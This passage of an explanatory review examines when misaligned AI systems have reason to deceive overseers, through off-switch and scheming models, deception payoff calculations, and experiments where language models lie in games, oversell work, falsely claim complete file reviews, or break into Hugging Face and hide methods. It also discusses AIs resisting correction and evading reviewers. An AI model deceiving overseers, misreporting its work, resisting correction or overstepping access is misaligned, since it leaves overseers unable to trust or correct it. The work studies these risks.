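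A larger difference in goals can remove the reason to deceive. Armstrong's follow-up, *Toy model*, includes a robot with the opposite goal, which is to have no boxes in the hole. This robot would have a reason to get the overseers out of the way if they could move the boxes or build another robot to do it. If they have only a camera and an off switch, being switched off doesn't hinder its goal, so it has no reason to deceive them.

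Penalising extra boxes would work in this example, but the right goal is much harder to write down for most real tasks. The model doesn't specify how bad the extra boxes are for the overseer. The robot would behave the same way whether five extra boxes were a nuisance or a disaster.

### Whether the goals would differ

Developers don't write goals directly into modern AI systems. They reward behaviour, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. An AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. Second, developers may reward the right thing, but the AI may learn a different goal. An AI trained to collect apples among monsters also collected shields for protection, and kept collecting them in a world without monsters.

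Neither of these systems hid anything. To deceive its developers during training, an AI must also understand that they are training it and care about what happens afterwards. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) studies AIs that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith calls this scheming and puts the chance of it at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat more capable than people, understands its situation, and has been through standard training on long, varied tasks.

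Some sceptics put the chance that training would produce such an AI by default below 1%. They argue that a language model learns what people mean by instructions and ethical rules from ordinary text, before it has any lasting goals. Later training only has to point the model at a goal it already understands. If a different goal leads to worse behaviour, training corrects it. The model can't be hiding that goal at this stage, because it has no goals about the distant future yet. They also argue that training adjusts a model to do better on the current examples, so training has no obvious way to create goals that extend beyond them.

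This argument depends on the order in which a model acquires understanding and long-term goals. It is fairly persuasive for a model that starts with short tasks and gets frequent correction, but less so if developers train models to pursue goals over months. Carlsmith is concerned mainly because many different goals could lead an AI to perform well in training for the sake of power later, while the honest goals that fit the training are much more specific. He accepts that training might select strongly against these power-seeking goals despite their number. For example, an AI with such a goal has to spend effort working out why it should cooperate, which could harm its performance.

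Both sides are estimating how often training would produce a misaligned AI with long-term goals. Even if the sceptics are right about that, such an AI could still have good reason to deceive its overseers.

### Whether the overseers would correct it

Salib and Goldstein expect companies to switch off or reprogram even a partly misaligned AI, because an AI whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less than a replacement with 80% overlap. They add that forcing the AI to work for its owner's goals would frustrate the AI's own goals almost as much as switching it off would.

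A company has reason to retrain a misaligned AI only if the improvement is worth more than the retraining costs. Suppose the AI's work over its remaining period of use is worth $10 million times the overlap between its goals and the company's, and retraining costs $1 million. Raising the overlap from 40% to 80% gains the company $4 million, so it retrains the AI. Raising it from 95% to 100% gains only $500,000, so the company leaves the AI as it is. An AI that knew this would lose nothing by admitting to a 5% misalignment.

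The overseers may not believe the 5%, however. An AI that admits to wanting slightly too many boxes can't easily prove that it wants nothing worse, and an AI with a much larger misalignment would also prefer to confess to a small one. Cautious overseers might therefore correct any AI that confesses. If they want to hear about small misalignments, they have to convince the AI that honesty won't leave it worse off, which requires a credible commitment from them.

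### The off-switch game

Almost any goal seems to give an AI something to lose from correction. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that would still leave its off switch alone, because it wants only what is good for a particular human but isn't sure what that is.

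The robot has a plan. It can carry the plan out immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, and that she knows which. Its three options are worth:

- acting immediately: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- letting her decide: 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops the plan if it is bad.

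The robot treats the human's decision as information about its own goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks its plan could be either good or bad for her.

The robot has less reason to defer if she makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability m, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10m, so the robot defers only if m is below 40%. If it were 95% sure that the plan was good, it would defer only if m was below 5%. A robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to accept any risk of error. Sometimes we would want a robot not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's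 choice always depends on just five statistics.

Designers shouldn't make the robot as uncertain as possible about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many options. They also warn that if the robot could learn the human's wishes in some other way, it might disable the off switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself.

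This robot has no goal of its own, so the game doesn't directly cover a misaligned AI. To extend it to one, suppose the robot gives weight w to her payoff and 1 − w to a goal of its own that is worth c whenever the plan goes ahead. Letting her decide saves her 10 when the plan is bad, but the robot loses c in the same cases. The robot therefore defers as long as 10w is greater than (1 − w)c. If w is 0.9, it defers for any c below 90.

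A small misalignment may therefore be harmless if the overseer mainly prevents things that the AI also wants to prevent. The result changes if she would discover the robot's own concern and remove it, because c then includes everything the robot would have gained later by pursuing that concern, which could be much more than 90.

### When the AI is sure of the wrong thing

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an AI can be uncertain about some things and still be confidently wrong about others. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which an AI learns a person's goals from what the person does.

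In Carey's example, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which, so the AI would normally learn from her orders. But in one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI calculates the −50 as +54. It then expects at least 2 from the risky action either way, so it takes that action whatever she orders.

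The sign error coincides with the bad outcome 5% of the time, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so no way of giving orders has a positive average payoff. An off switch that the AI can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it.

Carey then tries several repairs:

- Building the AI so that it must obey a shutdown order raises the human's average payoff to 0.9. But if the faulty AI can avoid situations in which the switch works, it does so.
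- Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works properly, so it is useless.
- Compensating the AI for what it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the switch costs it a little, but fails if avoiding the switch earns it a little.

Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on one small, verified part of the system, so that it can work even if other parts have errors. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similarly negative result for AIs that only maximise expected reward, and extends earlier work on resistance to shutdown.

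Uncertainty therefore gives the AI a reason to accept correction only when the AI thinks it might be making the mistake its overseers want to correct. Garber and colleagues showed that even an AI with the same goals as its overseers might not defer to them if each side had information the other lacked. The off-switch game is still a counterexample to the claim that every goal-directed AI has a reason to resist its overseers.

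### What the AI could gain by waiting

An AI may also have little to lose from correction if it can get what it wants first. Carlsmith compares two AIs that can each make a dozen paperclips before their developers catch and modify them. One wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks it could make 10⁷⁰ after taking over the world. Even if it thought the chance of success was one in a trillion, it would expect 10⁵⁸ paperclips on average from waiting to try. The other wants at least one paperclip to exist. It could use extra power to check that the paperclip still existed, but it would gain very little from that compared with making one now.

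Both AIs want something their developers don't, but only the ambitious one has a strong reason to pretend. Carlsmith points out that many people could use a billion dollars and yet don't try to start billion-dollar companies, because trying would demand a lot of them and would probably fail. A modest goal can still give an AI enough reason to pretend if it has no better option. If the second AI couldn't make any paperclips during training, even a slim chance of making one later might justify pretending. Pretending also requires little sacrifice from an AI that already wants most of what its training rewards.

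Patience also matters. If an AI cares about gold coins only over the next six months but couldn't escape its overseers for a year, escaping won't help it. And an AI that expects many others to join an uprising may expect to get only a small share of the power, or none.

### Whether deception would work

An AI that conceals its goals during training so that it can pursue them later needs those goals to survive training. Carlsmith doubts that it could count on this, because developers keep adjusting a model even when it performs well, and its goals might change in the process. If they did, the AI would have given up whatever it could have gained by acting on its original goals earlier.

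If the overseers were certain to catch any misbehavior, the AI would behave well, but only while that oversight lasted. Apollo Research describes such an AI as possibly safe in practice, but warns that the arrangement could be fragile.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* studies overseers who hide from the AI whether a task is real or a test. Suppose nine tasks in ten are tests, and the AI gains 10 by misbehaving on a real task but loses 5 by misbehaving on a test. Misbehaving would lose it 3.5 on average, so it behaves. An AI that stood to gain 1,000 from a real task would misbehave, since its average gain is 95.5, but nine times in ten the task would be a test and the AI would reveal its misalignment. The overseers benefit either way, provided the AI can't tell tests from real tasks.

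Whether an AI deceives its overseers depends on how risky it believes deception is, and that belief may be wrong. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models AIs whose picture of the world leaves out some possibilities. Such an AI may keep deceiving people because its experience never corrects its estimate of the risk, and a heavier penalty doesn't help if the AI can't recognise when it applies. The paper concludes that safety depends more on an AI's built-in assumptions than on the size of rewards and penalties. This is convincing for penalties the AI misjudges, but a penalty it expects and understands should still deter it. Mistakes can also help the overseers, since an AI that overestimates their vigilance has less reason to lie.

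Another response is to train the AI not to deceive. Some alignment researchers doubt that this would last, because whether deception would serve an AI's goals depends on its situation, and training it to avoid deceptive thoughts does not change that situation. Suppose an AI has learned to drop any thought of getting around human reviewers. It notices that long orders to a laboratory come back late and looks for a way to reduce the delay. It might start sending orders in small batches at busy times, which would get them past the reviewers without the AI having thought about reviewers at all.

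On this view, developers have to change the AI's goals or its circumstances so that deception really doesn't help it, or understand its reasoning well enough to stop it from ever finding out that deception would help. The argument is a good reason not to rely on honesty shown in simple cases, but it doesn't show that trained honesty must fail. An AI could come to value honesty for its own sake, and deception would then go against something it values even if nobody found out.

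### The effect of the stakes

The premises can be combined in one calculation. Suppose an AI gives weight w to its overseer's payoff and 1 − w to its own concern. If it is honest, the overseer corrects it, and both payoffs are zero. Deception succeeds with probability 0.8, in which case the AI's own concern gains 10 and the overseer loses 10. If it fails, the AI loses 5 on its combined scale. The value of deception to the AI is then

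0.8 × [10(1 − w) − 10w] − 0.2 × 5 = 7 − 16w

which is positive if w is below about 0.44. If success gains the AI's own concern 1,000 instead, the value is

0.8 × [1,000(1 − w) − 10w] − 0.2 × 5 = 799 − 808w

and deception pays for any w below about 0.99. An AI with a w of 0.9 would be honest in the first case and deceptive in the second, although it cares about its overseer to the same degree in both. In the earlier model of advice, the gain from a lie shrank with the square of the bias. It need not shrink here, because the overseer either corrects the AI or doesn't.

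The more an AI would gain from deception, the lower the chance of success it needs to have a reason to deceive. An AI with no concern for the overseer needs a chance above one-third if it would gain 10, but only about 0.5% if it would gain 1,000.

Both scales are assumed, and the effect of w depends on how much each payoff can vary, so w is not a percentage of goodwill. The calculation therefore can't establish that real AIs with a small misalignment would deceive anyone, but it shows how much can depend on the stakes.

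### Harm to people and motivation for the AI

People sometimes call a misalignment small because it would do little harm, and sometimes because it would give the AI little reason to act on it. These can come apart, as the same calculation shows with different gains and losses:

| Gain to the AI's own concern | Loss to the overseer | Deception pays if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 |
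| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the AI has a strong motive to do something that barely hurts the overseer. In the last row, deception would be a hundred times as harmful as in the second row, but even slight concern for the overseer prevents it. Raising the gain and the loss together, as in the third row, hardly changes the threshold, because it depends mostly on how the AI's gain compares with the overseer's loss.

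The threshold also doesn't measure how strong the motive is. With a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 10, deception is worth about 7 to an AI with a w of 0.98 and 395 to one with a w of 0.5, though the overseer would lose 10 in both cases. Raising the penalty for failure from 5 to just over 40 would deter the first AI, but deterring the second would take a penalty of nearly 2,000. Modest safeguards could therefore be enough to deter a slightly misaligned AI, even if it has some reason to deceive.

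### Making honesty more valuable

Overseers can also change the calculation by improving the outcome for an honest AI. Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law, people and highly capable AIs would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disabling the other first. They don't expect new punishments to help much, because a misaligned AI already expects its owners to switch it off. In the calculation above, if an AI caught deceiving fares the same as one that confesses, then with a gain and loss of 10, deception is the better choice for any w below one-half, however small its chance of success.

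Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would solve this. They think people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and that such rights mostly benefit one side at the other's expense. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages instead. People could then trade computing power for, say, a cancer treatment, and both sides would gain from keeping the peace.

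Suppose honesty leads to a trade worth 4 to the AI's own concern and 4 to the overseer. With a possible gain of 10 from deception, the threshold for w falls from 0.44 to 0.19. With a possible gain of 1,000, it stays above 0.98, so a small trade would do little to deter an ambitious AI. Salib and Goldstein reply that the gains from trade would grow enormous over many years, and that violence would destroy them. They expect people to have something to sell even if AIs become better at every task, because an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on some tasks.

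Their reply is strongest for AIs that depend on human work. An AI that could take over and easily replace that work would lose much less by ending the trade. AIs would also still have some reasons to deceive under contracts, since an AI that wants peace can still lie about what it is selling.

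## Experiments that vary the goals of language models

Researchers can create a conflict of interest between a language model and someone else by describing a goal in the model's prompt or by training the model to achieve certain results. Most experiments compare conflict with no conflict, or keep the conflict the same and change something else. Very few vary the size of the conflict.

### A graded bias in the advice game

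In a preprint, Hasani Balyani and colleagues varied goal divergence by making language models the speaker in the Crawford–Sobel game. They told each model the state (a number from 0 to 1), its bias (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12) and the payoff rule, and the model then sent a short message. Eight models each saw 200 states for every combination of bias and prompt wording, which produced 39,569 messages.

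The listener was a statistical program that had learned from other messages how a speaker's words related to the state. To measure how much the messages revealed, the researchers divided the states into 20 equal ranges. A score of 1 means the messages always identified the right range, and 0 means they carried no information.

| Bias | Information from the models | Information in the best equilibrium |
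|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages. The other models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at the largest bias they still revealed about four and a half times as much as the equilibrium allows.

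The models mostly stated the truth plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A listener who knows this can subtract the bias, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. At a bias of 0.04, the models' typical loss was 0.0016, the same as for exact honesty and about a ninth of the loss in equilibrium.

A listener who believed the message would take exactly the action that best serves the model's goal, so the size of the exaggeration is not evidence that the model was reluctant to lie. Results were nearly the same whether prompts stressed payoffs or honesty. But most messages contained only a number, which may have been a request for an action rather than a claim about the state.

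### Ability without inclination

The models might have avoided the equilibrium because they couldn't work it out. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the best equilibrium has. The four reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer, could then often state one of its intervals correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The other four models almost never stated one correctly.

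A further test gave the models a number of intervals that was too high for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the wrong number and stated a correct interval in 9% to 35% of its messages, which suggests that it was calculating. No other model did so more than 2% of the time. GPT-5.5 usually used the wrong number and sent labels such as "Interval 9", so it may have been reproducing the standard formula, which probably appears in the models' training data.

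None of the reasoning models used the equilibrium intervals without the hint, although they correctly answered 91% of the questions about what speaker and listener wanted. They also had no reason to use them, since giving the hint increased the model's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The loss rose because the program couldn't recover exact states from vague messages. The experiment separates the ability to be strategically vague from the inclination, but only where vagueness doesn't benefit the model, so it can't show what these models would do if vagueness reduced their loss.

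An error in the listener program initially led the researchers to the opposite conclusion about ability. The program took the first number in each message and converted these numbers into states with a single straight line. This worked for bare numbers, but after the hint a model might send "Interval 7", which the program read as 7, and then a range from 0.51 to 0.74, which it read as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven equilibrium intervals correctly in 80% of its messages, but the program found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17.

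When the researchers wrote a separate rule for each type of message, the program found six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the seven intervals and score of 0.53 at equilibrium. They also compared the wording of every message with the correct intervals, which required no statistical estimate. The figures in the table don't depend on this correction because they come from prompts that gave no hint.

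### Four games from conflict to alignment

Experimenters can also vary the conflict by changing the game. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Harmony and a fourth game. Harmony involves hardly any conflict, because each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does. In half the games, the players exchanged one-sentence messages before each round.

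In the study, players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. The reduction was between 39 and 52 percentage points in every game, with no steady trend from conflict to alignment. Players who could talk also earned more in all four games. The results show that talking was useful to these models, but not whether deception was, because Lorè and colleagues didn't measure whether the messages were honest.

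They also had the model Qwen 2.5 play 600 games of Harmony without messages. In 591 of them, both players changed their action every round, although switching could only hurt them. A model that behaves this erratically may break its word without having planned to mislead anyone, so studies that count every broken announcement as a lie may overcount lies.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that 44% of agents' announcements in a game about a shared environment didn't match their next move, even when the agents had no permission to lie. With permission, the share rose to 65%. Some of the 44% may be inconsistency rather than lying, but the increase is harder to explain that way. Almost all of it came from agents announcing an attack on one target and then attacking another, which rose from 17% to 34%.

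More deception doesn't necessarily bring more success. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models bid against each other for contracts, and most deceived without permission. Explicit permission to deceive raised a measure of the deception in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 but didn't help it win. In a version with several rounds of bidding, some of the strongest models won 80% of the time without permission and 66% with it.

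### One player with a different goal

In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) changed the goal of a single player in Werewolf, a party game about hidden roles. Two of the eight players are werewolves, who secretly eliminate a villager each night. The other six, the villagers, try to identify the werewolves and vote them out. One villager, the Seer, can learn a player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect one player from attack.

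The player under study had one of three goals: to help its own team win, to stay alive whatever happened to the team, or to make the other team win. Four language models played 30 games for each combination of role and goal. The goals differ in kind and are not points on a scale, although making the other team win is clearly further from the team's goal than staying alive is.

When everyone supported their own team, the villagers won about 71% of the games. A single villager-side player who cared only about survival lowered the team's win rate by about 14 percentage points on average, but few of the individual drops were statistically significant. A saboteur did more damage, with the largest drop, 57 points, coming from a Seer secretly working for the werewolves.

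The Doctor's choices show the change in goals most directly. This table gives the share of nights on which the Doctor protected itself:

| Doctor's goal | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the team | 6% | 15% | 9% | 14% |
| Stay alive | 38% | 70% | 24% | 33% |
| Sabotage the team | 17% | 60% | 16% | 21% |

A larger difference in goals didn't always mean more secrecy. Seers that supported the team revealed their role or findings in 53% of their statements, compared with 45% for saboteurs and 37% for those that only wanted to survive. Examples of the models' private reasoning suggest why. A Seer that only wanted to survive kept quiet to avoid attention, while a saboteur first shared genuine findings so that others would believe it when it later invented evidence against innocent villagers.

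Although the survivors kept quiet, their chance of staying alive was not significantly higher than that of players who supported the team, because silence can look suspicious and speaking can attract an attack.

Fauchard and colleagues found that a program could usually group the models' private reasoning by goal, but the models' public statements looked much alike whichever goal they had. Other players mostly failed to identify the player with the different goal, even when prompts asked them to look. The study compared how similar the statements were overall and didn't check whether each one was true, so it can't show how often the models lied. Deception is also a normal part of Werewolf, and the models were following goals the researchers had assigned.

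### Conflict compared with no conflict

Some experiments use tasks closer to ordinary work. *DecepEval* (2026) covers 28 professional settings and pairs a neutral version of each task with one that gives the model a reason to deceive. The reason can be a conflict of interest, pressure, an incentive or an opportunity. All nine models tested, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral version, deceived more when given a reason. The comparison shows the effect of adding a reason, but not how that effect grows with the size of a conflict.

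A model that says something false may not know the truth. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) therefore first checks that a customer-service model knows what the customer is entitled to. It then gives the model an incentive to serve the company at the customer's expense, and separately tests instructions that openly call for deception. Across 18 models, the amount of deception under an incentive alone varied widely between model families and between types of business.

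Earlier studies tested single models that had a reason to act against their operators. In 2024, Apollo Research tested models with and without a strongly stated goal. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined a conflict of goals with a threat of replacement. The threat alone could give a model a motive to act against its operator, even if their goals otherwise agreed. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) cites the Apollo study as evidence of scheming and *Agentic Misalignment* as evidence that models act against their operator when goals conflict.

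Both studies used staged situations, which limits what they can show about how models behave in real work. A model may take a strongly worded goal as an order to put that goal above everything else. It may also suspect a test, which would probably make it behave better and cause the results to understate the problem. But a model could also treat an obviously artificial situation as a story and act more boldly than it would in a real one.

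### What the listeners know

In their own experiment, Casey and colleagues kept the goals fixed and changed what the listeners knew. Four agents in a Minecraft-based game each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is the "death room". An agent alone in a food room earns 2 points, two agents who share one earn 1 point each, and three or more earn nothing. An agent in the death room loses 1 point. One agent knows which room is the death room, and nobody tells it to lie.

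If all four avoid the death room, they can earn at most 6 points together, an average of 1.5 each. If one enters it and the other three each have a food room to themselves, those three earn 2 each and the victim gets −1. The informed agent can therefore expect to gain half a point by luring someone into the death room, while the victim loses 2.5. An agent that valued the other players' points at more than a third of its own would do better to tell the truth.

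Eight recent models each played the informed agent 49 times, and they behaved deceptively in 73% of the runs. The rate was 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, but 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include silence. Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that put someone else in the death room. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs, which is deception under a narrower definition too.

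*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, separates incentive, capability and the circumstances that trigger deception. It concludes that systems with enough incentive and capability "inevitably" deceive when circumstances trigger it. The results for GPT-5.6 Terra count against a claim this strong. The model had the same incentive and faced the same mix of opponents as the other models, yet it named the death room outright in 78% of its runs.

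Deception also gained the informed agents little. They had a food room to themselves in 91% of runs, and this share hardly depended on whether they were honest. One reason is that other agents often distrusted honest warnings. When the informed agent named the death room, an agent still entered it in 81% of the runs.

Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying which one. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. The deception rate dropped from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, while Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 remained highly deceptive. Honest warnings worked much better, with somebody entering the death room in one of 229 honest runs, compared with 88% of honest runs before the agents were told.

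The listeners seem to have pressed the informed agent to identify itself, so it could no longer keep quiet and had to either tell the truth or say something false. The change made deception rarer overall, but the number of runs with open falsehoods rose from one to 42. Nearly all of these falsehoods were denials of having the information.

In another variation, the informed agent was told that the death room was permanently fatal. This should have discouraged models that gave much weight to the other agents' welfare, but only Claude Opus 5 changed substantially, from 100% to 76%. The models may have cared little about the harm, or not taken a death in a game seriously.

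The experiment has no version in which the agents' interests coincide, so it can't show how much of the deception the conflict caused. The instructions also asked agents to maximise their score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret, which could have encouraged it to withhold it. Three other language models classified the messages, and people checked only 24 of the runs.

A further test shows that the value of deception depends on the audience. Casey and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent and three copies of Gemma 4 as the listeners. Qwen deceived in 86% of runs and had a food room to itself in 80%. They then made Qwen more honest by adjusting its internal activity while it ran. With the strongest adjustment, it never deceived, but it had a room to itself in only 27% of runs.

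The Gemma listeners usually believed Qwen's warnings and could reach a food room first. Honesty therefore put Qwen at a disadvantage with trusting listeners, although it had done Qwen almost no harm with the distrustful ones in the main experiment. The adjustment may also have made Qwen a worse player, but Casey and colleagues think the change in behaviour is the more likely explanation.

### Goals acquired in training

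All these models received their goals, or at least their incentives, in a prompt. Such experiments show what a model will do for a goal it has just been given, but real misalignment would more likely come from training. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) studied trained goals in simple simulated robots in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, before language models could hold such conversations.

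They first trained a team of robots to share information and maximise their combined reward. They then replaced one with a robot that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the others kept their existing rules. The new robot learned to send manipulative messages when rewards were limited or the robots needed the same resources. It ignored the others' rewards but had no goal of harming them. Its teammates had learned to rely on honest messages and couldn't learn to distrust it during this stage, so they were much like the credulous listeners in the theory.

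El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and another language model played the customers, voters and readers. One training method reinforced the messages that the audience preferred, and the other also taught the models to predict what the audience thought of each message. A separate model judged whether the messages misrepresented the facts. This table gives the share that did:

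| Task and model | Before training | Trained on preferences | Trained on preferences and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The rates rose in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. But most increases were small. The best-known result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. El and Zou's abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the tables these figures come from different training methods.

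Greater success and greater deception didn't always go together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading after training on preferences, but the audience chose them hardly any more often. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. In a separate test, people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56% of the time, but very few of those pitches were misleading, so most of the improvement must have come from something else. The study compares models before and after training, so it provides little evidence about how results would change if the audience's interests and the training goal were closer together.

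Training can also affect a model's ability and inclination to deceive separately. In the customer-service experiment, training for honesty made the model deceive less when it had an incentive to. Training that rewarded successful deception didn't make the model lie more often when it had an incentive, but did make its lies more convincing in some conversations, a change that counting lies wouldn't detect.

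### Overselling and narrow divergence

Misleading behaviour in everyday use may come from a much smaller difference in goals. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 Redwood Research essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished after skipping the difficult parts. He finds this most often on long tasks whose results are hard to check.

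Greenblatt suspects that AIs oversell their work because training rewards work for looking successful. On this account, the goals of the AI and its user match almost completely when a result is easy to check, because the simplest way to look successful is to do the job properly. Their goals differ when a poor result can pass for a good one, which is also when the AI is least likely to get caught. A small difference in goals can therefore lead to frequent overselling on some tasks and almost none on others.

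He doubts that the models have a coherent hidden goal or deceive on purpose, and he has not seen Anthropic's models tell a plainly intentional lie. When he asks a model whether it completed all its instructions, it typically admits at once that it didn't. Someone with a secret plan would have a reason to keep lying when questioned, so these admissions fit his explanation better than scheming does. The models' reports can still mislead, and other AI systems that are supposed to review the work sometimes believe them.

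His account rests mainly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are older than the Claude models in the death-room game, and he often gives models unusually hard tasks. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that this particular behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year. Casey and colleagues cite independent evidence of a similar problem from Smyth and colleagues (2026), who asked agents to review a set of files. In most runs the agents skipped some files, and in most of those runs they hid this or falsely claimed a complete review.

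The most serious recent case also seems to have involved a narrow goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. According to Casey and colleagues, some agents also tried out ways to hide how they had obtained their solutions.

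If METR is right about the motive, the agents did real damage without having any goal beyond success on the test. They and their developers both wanted the tasks solved but differed over which methods were acceptable. Under measures that compare preferences over outcomes, the size of that difference depends on whether the break-in counts as part of the outcome. A measure based only on test scores would have shown the agents' and developers' goals as nearly identical.
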